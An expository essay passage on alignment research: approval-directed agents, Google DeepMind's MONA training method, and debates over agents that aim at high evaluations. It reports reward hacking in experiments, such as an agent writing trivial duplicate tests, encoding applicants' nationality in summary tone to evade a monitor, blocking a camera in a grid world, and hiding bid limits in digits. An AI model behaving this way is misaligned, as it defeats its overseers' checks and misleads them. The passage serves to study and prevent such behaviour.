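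Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that this optimism depends on how a model of human judgment generalizes. The model might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get their idea of utility or their way of reasoning slightly wrong. It could predict people's verdicts well in ordinary situations, but in a new one, the action that maximizes the mistaken utility might kill the user, and the model would still predict approval.

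Christiano was not convinced by this objection. To a person, the prediction that users would endorse their own deaths is absurd, so the dispute is about how hard it is for a model to recognize that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. If people recognize this easily only because they are human, Yudkowsky's worry stands. But a model trained on a large amount of human writing probably shares some of that advantage, at least for actions whose consequences are obvious from their description.

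Ryan Carey, whose work on quantilizers appeared earlier, replied that Christiano's argument seems right for actions drawn from the range of things people do, but not for an agent that optimizes. Typical actions near the right answer may be safe even if the model badly overrates a few extreme ones nearby. An optimizing agent takes the available action with the highest score, so its safety depends on the model's worst overestimate among those actions. That overestimate is likely to be larger when the agent compares more actions.

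### How many actions the agent compares

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that inputs that fool the evaluator are a much smaller danger when an agent chooses single actions than when it chooses whole plans, because there are exponentially fewer possible actions than plans. He expects the problem to be fairly mild when the set of actions is small. But if an action can be a three-paragraph text, he expects some of the possible texts to seriously mislead the evaluator, and he expects a smart agent to find them. He also makes a broader argument against agents that aim at high evaluations, including ones that are not approval-directed.

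The number of actions an agent compares matters for the same reason as the number of drafts in best-of-n. When the top-rated 0.1% of drafts were overrated, the chance of a bad pick was 1% with ten drafts and 63% with 1,000. If an action is a 200-word text and a writer has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible actions. At any realistic error rate, an agent that could compare them all would almost certainly find overrated ones.

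No agent could score 10²⁰⁰ texts one by one, so the number of possible texts is only an upper limit on how many it compares. If the agent has a language model draft 16 messages and sends the one with the highest predicted rating, it compares 16 options, and its chance of picking an overrated one is 1.6%. If developers instead train the language model over thousands of rounds to write messages with high predicted ratings, the selection is much stronger, although the agent still acts one message at a time. For approval-directed agents that produce text, the search method therefore matters more than the fact that they rate single actions.

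If an agent takes 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, a planner that ranks whole sequences selects from 10²⁰ of them. The approval-directed agent rates only 200 actions, but at the error rate above it has about an 18% chance of taking at least one overrated action.

An approval-directed agent can still produce a sequence of actions that random choice would almost never produce. As with the ten districts' quantilizers, the factors multiply, here to as much as 10²⁰, so the density-ratio bound doesn't rule out a harmful combination of approved actions. The protection comes from how the agent searches. It can reach a profitable combination only if each step looks best in its own right, whereas a planner will pursue any such combination it finds.

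### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind based a training method on this difference. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. The slanted briefing is an example, because it is rewarded only when the later ratings arrive.

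Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward and on every reward that follows. MONA trains it on the immediate reward rᴵ plus an approval reward rᴬ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects:

$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Under MONA, later rewards don't influence the training of earlier actions at all, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up later rewards. It still has an incentive to make the present action look good to the overseer. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that this is progress because single actions are easier to judge than sequences of actions and usually do less harm. A single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation,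 and it can't first lead the overseer into a situation that no human has seen before.

In theory, the method can do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval reward for an action equals the total reward the expert would collect after it. The agent then takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. Choosing this way at every step gives a total reward at least as high as the expert's. If the approval comes from an optimal policy instead, the agent's behavior is also optimal. Both results concern the specified reward, which may differ from what people want.

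Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an earlier Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The agent earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

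The second environment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first summarized an application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality in the summary. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than this and was almost never penalized. It had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

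Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a grid of 16 squares where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, with a limit of 50 steps, so an agent can score higher by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, even though this takes more steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. In another experiment, MONA training removed this behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

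These results give good evidence that shortening the training horizon removes incentives for multi-step hacks, but less evidence about the role of approval. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the results hardly changed. In Camera Dropbox, they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no real overseer could supply for a problem people hadn't solved. When they added noise to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably, although an intermediate horizon could restore good performance without hacking.

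Ordinary training also doesn't always produce the hacks. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in the digits of their bids, but ended up bidding competitively, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspected problems with the training setup and considered the result inconclusive.

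### What the approval may depend on

MONA's protection requires the overseer to judge how promising an action seems without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in the loan environment. A fixed copy of the language model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that did not mention nationality but whose tone led the fixed copy to use it, so the hack returned even though training optimized only one step ahead.

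Predictions can also make approval depend on outcomes again. An overseer could ask a prediction market how well each summary will turn out. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer will then approve the summary without understanding why. Approval is safest when overseers rate an action by how much it would help them if they had to finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better by predicting how useful an action will be to the agent, while still approving only actions whose purpose they understand.

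The city faces a similar choice with its flood plans. It can simulate each reservoir and base its approval on the simulated damage, but the agent can then exploit faults in the simulation. If a panel instead bases its approval on the engineers' explanation, the agent can exploit only what the panel misunderstands, though it will miss designs whose benefits appear only when someone runs them.

MONA gives up strategies that people can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it proved brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Giving up such moves is pointless in Go, which has an exact rule for who wins. MONA makes more sense where the reward may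 be wrong and nobody can be sure of detecting the error. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking.

MONA doesn't stop hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers saw some of this, and a penalty for long programs removed the incentive. They recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. MONA also can't rule out multi-step hacks. Each step of such a hack might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired its own aims, which it pursues without encouragement from the reward.

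A reader of the blog post asked whether MONA would simply train agents to please their judges. Shah replied that a weak agent would more likely be inefficient than useless. He would relax the rule about outcomes slightly by letting the overseer see the immediate consequence of each click. If the agent clicks the wrong link while booking a restaurant, the overseer can then approve of going back. This reply is convincing for small, reversible actions, but less so if one action is a long text or a signed contract.

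### Learning the approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers, trained on sampled behavior, estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to the intended behavior and to the hack. The approval reward was the difference between the two estimates. The figures in the first two rows below come from results released by the original researchers.

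| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it usually failed to do anything useful. This could mean that MONA kept it safe despite a poor overseer, or that the approval was too weak to teach it to hack or to do the task. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers. The experiment was too short to test the second possibility, which is the one that matters for value models.

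The MONA experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid, so nobody has yet shown how the method performs with a learned overseer on the long tasks that AI agents now carry out.

### Pride as approval-direction

Byrnes looks to people, rather than algorithms, for evidence that an approval-directed mind could work. He argues that people resemble one when they act out of pride in their self-image. His example is Alex, who prides himself on his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who also values honesty. Alex would love to earn Hugh's praise, and could probably do it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes the plan unattractive to him now.

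The imagined Hugh corresponds to the present evaluator in Demski's comparison. The real Hugh would be pleased once the trick had succeeded, but Alex judges the plan by how Hugh would see it today. Byrnes attributes the effect to an innate reward in the human brain, which he calls "Approval Reward". He says people can get a small burst of pleasure just from thinking of themselves as honest, even when nobody else will ever know.

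If Byrnes is right, a kind of approval-direction is compatible with general intelligence, which abstract arguments alone can't establish. But it is only one motive among several, and Byrnes notes that Alex may trick Hugh anyway if other considerations outweigh his pride. Alex also follows what he believes Hugh values, which may differ from what Hugh does value, and a person's imagined judge can even be a cartoon character.

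One commenter objected to this last point because no feedback loop corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. The commenter also knew of nobody in philosophy or long-term strategy who was mainly motivated by the approval of imaginary or historical figures, and thought that people in those fields mostly seek approval from one another. Byrnes replied that if some people sometimes act this way, then a brain can do it, and studying how it works might suggest something useful. He said that he wasn't proposing to copy pride into machines, that he had no plan for making advanced AI safe, and that he didn't know whether this line of thought would lead to one.

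Christiano's proposals do include such a loop. The overseer should sometimes require the agent to consult a real person even when the agent has predicted the answer correctly, so that it also asks when it is wrongly confident. In a later version, people review a small random share of the agent's actions with the help of AI assistants, and the agent learns from their scores. This loop would soon correct the error in the growing lake example, which recurs at every step, but would be slow to correct a rare error. If a panel reviewed one action in 100 and the agent took an overrated action once in 1,000 steps, the panel would see one such action every 100,000 steps on average, and would still have to recognize it.

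## Agents that aim at high evaluations

An approval-directed agent can take an overrated action by accident, but an agent might also look for such actions on purpose. In many of the earlier examples, the amount of search and the aim behind it vary together, though each can vary without the other. Best-of-1,000 selects strongly among drafts that nobody wrote to score highly on the value model, while a firm that knows the model overrates lakes can exploit that error with a single draft.

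*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this distinction to "helper" models, which developers use to train or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it has an incentive to, for instance because the helper supplies its training signal, and less likely to if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including its available computing power.

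### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner centered an argument on the proposer's aim in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. He imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school and who can choose what the boy will care about. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well, while evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

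Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He thinks of plans, imagines how she would rate each one, and picks the one she would rate highest. At first, the best way to earn a high rating is to work hard, so the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices his mother's crush on his gym teacher, which unconsciously leads her to rate plans higher if they keep him near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time near the gym. As he becomes far more intelligent, he studies how she rates plans and finds stranger mistakes. In Turner's example, scribbling odd symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the imagined mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

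Like evaluation-child, value-child predicts outcomes and compares them by an internal rating. In the second essay, he arrives at school and finds his friends discussing a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him distracted in math class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. If he rates an option too highly, he ends up working less than he wanted to. The same mistake benefits evaluation-child, who wants only a high rating.

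One commenter pointed out that value-child could still make a terrible mistake. He might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed, and claims only that value-child has no reason to look for such mistakes and has a reason to avoid any he can foresee.

### What counts as a grader-optimizer

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if the output of some grader is the main or only thing it optimizes. An example is a person whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun uses a grader but is not a grader-optimizer. The definition concerns how the trained agent makes decisions, so using grades in training doesn't necessarily produce a grader-optimizer.

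The grader also doesn't have to exist. An agent could aim at the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while. The definition therefore covers agents that aim at an idealized judge's evaluations, as in some forms of indirect normativity. An agent that searches for the flood plan with the highest V is a grader-optimizer too.

Turner doubts that a wiser judge would solve the problem. He argues that even if the judges were people with greatly enhanced abilities who spent 5,000 years on each plan, some of the vast number of possible plans would impair their thinking and lead them to give an enormously high rating. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that a sensible judge would spend the first 4,999 years on careful self-improvement, and would return an error instead of reading any plan that still seemed unsafe to evaluate. Turner answered that this works only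 if the whole procedure has no exploitable mistakes. Dai's judge is harder to mislead than one who has to rate every plan, but nobody can rule out a plan that would mislead even this judge.

Turner makes an exception for an AI system that works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program, and shuts itself off. The idealized advisers give one answer, and the system never searches for a plan they would rate highly. Similarly, the city can either ask a panel to design a reservoir or search for the design the panel would rate highest.

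One reader objected that a judge could offer the same protection by rating "run the recommended program and shut off" 1 and everything else 0. Turner accepted this for a judge that only has to compare two texts. But if the judge has to understand the plan, a dangerous program could be disguised as the recommended one, so he still thought, tentatively, that the direct computation was safer. He also conceded that graders that approve only a few plans listed in advance leave nothing to exploit. His argument concerns plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are also the plans that make a search worthwhile.

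### A few plans or every plan

Turner also objects to any design that ranks all possible plans and carries out the best. He thinks the optimizer's curse is mild in everyday life. A researcher choosing among three projects might be grumpy while considering the second and wrongly reject it. The loss is small, because all three projects came from ordinary habits of thought and the researcher's errors about them are modest. By contrast, a search over every plan includes the one that the grader overrates most, however bizarre. Turner therefore regards exhaustive search as a different kind of process from human planning, which consists mostly of deciding what to think about next.

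Charles Foster, who gave feedback on both essays, explained the difference by what an agent considers. An agent that ranks all plans considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it used a particular method to generate plans. If it did, it would predict that an exhaustive search returns a plan that misleads the evaluation, and it would choose another method.

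Many proposals for supervising AI rely on the hope that evaluating a plan is easier than generating one. A city's engineer can usually check a reservoir's capacity faster than a firm can design the reservoir. Turner argues that this advantage disappears once the generator knows how the evaluator works and aims at a high rating. The evaluator then has to be right about every plan it might receive, because the generator needs to find only one mistake. If the engineer never reads the soil survey, for example, a dishonest firm can hide evidence of a weak foundation there.

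Turner personally estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". His critics mostly dispute that it is unnecessary, which would be true only if developers had a better way to get good plans.

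### Where few plans come from

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the blog post on MONA, argued that considering only two or three plans does not by itself add safety, because any useful AI system has to act on strongly selected plans. If one of a system's three candidates is an excellent reservoir design, some earlier process picked those three out of an enormous number of worse ones, and safety depends on what that process selected for. Taking the best of three drafts adds only 1.6 bits of selection, but the drafting model may already carry ten bits from its training.

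Shah considered several reasons why a short list of plans might be safe. The plans might closely resemble ones people had already tried, which he thought would help for a while, but people will eventually want new plans. The plans might come from a safe subset, but then someone has to identify that subset and explain why the system stays within it. Or the selection might be weak, in which case the system probably isn't very capable.

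This reply shows that a list isn't safe just because it is short. It doesn't refute Foster's point, because an agent that chooses its own search methods could avoid the ones likely to produce misleading plans. But to do that, the agent would have to predict where its own evaluation fails.

### Values can be wrong too

Shah's other main objection was that the mother might not succeed in producing value-child. She could end up with a boy who values challenging things that require hard work and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, developers who reward an AI system for making diamonds might sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, and so teach it to value pictures. It is therefore unfair to compare a flawed judge with perfectly instilled values.

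Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. One student might care slightly more about grades and another about learning, and both would probably do well at school. Shah agreed, but said that a judge doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining mistakes.

Foster gave the clearest argument on Turner's side. Developers of a grader-optimizer have to make the agent aim at the intended judge and also build a judge that withstands everything the agent might try. Developers of a value-based agent need only the right aim, because the agent itself will then work to avoid being misled. Shah replied that both difficulties come from how hard it is to evaluate an AI system's plans accurately. Developers who solved that problem could instill the right values, and could also build a judge that an agent can safely aim at.

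Shah admitted that this argument was loose, since an 80% solution might be enough to instill good values, while a judge that an agent aims at might need a solution above 99%. Foster's count seems to favor value-based agents if that gap is large, but not if a few mistaken rewards in training are enough to instill the wrong value. At the end of the exchange, Foster still thought value-based agents were more promising, and Shah still thought the matter was unclear. For tasks where people don't yet know what they want, Shah leaned toward grader-optimizers, because a judge can rate plans higher if they help people work that out.

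### An agent that tests its own concept

A value-based agent may also end up searching for errors unintentionally. Shah imagines an AI system that values diamonds and runs a vast fleet of factories. A new process would save energy but leave some impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001% saving is huge at that scale, so the system examines its concept of a diamond to see how much impurity the concept allows. Its search for ways to save energy has become a search through borderline cases of the concept, and it may settle on stones that people wouldn't call diamonds.

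Foster replied that a system that cares about diamonds would notice the uncertainty and look first for savings that don't depend on a disputed case. This is plausible when the system is in doubt, but a system that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to notice. In the earlier lake example, a designer that sincerely wants a good park, and has learned that every extra hectare of lake improves it, will make the lake larger than 10 hectares.

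Turner later sketched a program for a value-based planner. It starts from a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, and accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an agent optimizing the output of an internal grader, and said he had no definition clear enough to tell the two apart. Turner's distinction is about motive, which is easy to see in the two boys but much harder to find in code.

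Dai cited human behavior as evidence that good intentions aren't enough. Humans consider only a few ideas at a time and don't set out to deceive themselves, yet they quite often join cults or adopt destructive ideologies. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts, but said the examples made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

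### Judges that learn

Byrnes thought that Turner's objection applied to simple graders, which never change and ignore whether a plan seems suspicious. A better grader could learn from experience and mark a plan down for looking dishonest. Shah added that the grader could evaluate the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and could prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent unless the grader improved too.

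Byrnes also argued that giving an agent a direct goal only hides the conflict. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent finds what it considers a clever way to make diamonds, but the programmer sees it as exploiting a loophole. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the definition of grader-optimization given above.

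Having the judge learn from results helps when its mistakes come to light early and do little harm. Such a judge would soon stop overrating drawings with attractive trees. But it would learn too late about a reservoir that fails in its first major storm, and an agent that aims at high ratings has a reason to favor designs with faults that the judge will discover too late.

### Three firms with 1,000 drafts each

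The flood plans show how much the aim matters when the amount of search stays the same. Suppose three firms each draft 1,000 plans and submit one. As before, the city's value model overrates one draft in 1,000 and ranks the overrated drafts above all others. The first firm ranks its drafts by its own tests, whose results are unrelated to the model's errors. The second also uses its own tests, but they put a tenth of the overrated plans at the top of its ranking, perhaps because its engineers learned from the same residents' ratings as the model. The third has a copy of the model and submits the draft with the highest U.

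| How the firm ranks its drafts | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the model overrates the submission |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests, unrelated errors | 0 | 0.1% |
| Own tests, a tenth of the errors shared | 0.13 | 10% |
| Copy of the city's model | 0.89 | 63% |

All three firms select equally strongly, so the density-ratio bound is the same for each. An exact formula separates the amount of selection from its direction:

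$$E_q[U - V] = E_p[U - V] + \rho\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's error, and ρ is the correlation between the error on a plan and q(x)/p(x), the factor by which selection multiplies that plan's probability. Both are calculated over the base distribution. The formula uses the same weighted average as the earlier chi-squared bound, and it applies only if every plan possible under q is also possible under p.

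In the example, σ is about 3.2 points and the square root is about 22 for every firm, so selection could add at most 71 points of error on average. It adds none for the first firm, about 9 points for the second and 63 for the third. The aim therefore affects the error even when the amount of selection is the same, but it does so through ρ, which is positive for the second firm even though that firm has never seen a score. The experiments by Gao and colleagues don't isolate this effect, because both best-of-n and reinforcement learning selected answers by the proxy's score.

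Shah's objection about wrong values applies to the first firm. Suppose its tests have flaws of their own and give their highest marks to one bad draft in 1,000. Its favorite draft is then bad 63% of the time, as often as the third firm's. If the firm could build its favorite without asking anyone, its honest aim would not benefit the city. The aim helps when the city scores the submission, because the model overrates only one in 1,000 of the first firm's submissions and so catches nearly all the bad ones. The model approves every bad plan from the third firm, which chose those plans for their scores.

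The aim matters less when all the errors are ordinary noise. In the earlier normal example, where true values and errors vary equally, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has a true value 2.29 standard deviations above the average. A firm that uses its own tests, which are equally noisy but have independent errors, finds an equally good plan. The only difference is that U overstates the first plan's value by 2.29 standard deviations and is right on average about the second.

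The number of drafts also understates the danger from a proposer that understands the model. Limiting each firm to three submissions restrains a firm that relies on retries, but not one that knows the model overrates lakes.

The city can't observe a firm's motives, and as long as the model is right, firms that aim at the score look like firms that aim at good plans. To tell them apart, the analysts could introduce a harmless error into the model. Suppose they add a small bonus for blue pump houses, tell nobody, and keep giving firms their scores. If the share of plans with blue pump houses rises from 5% to 40% over the next few rounds, while plans outside the scoring scheme show no such change, the firms are probably designing for the score. If the share stays at 5%, the firms may not have found the bonus yet.
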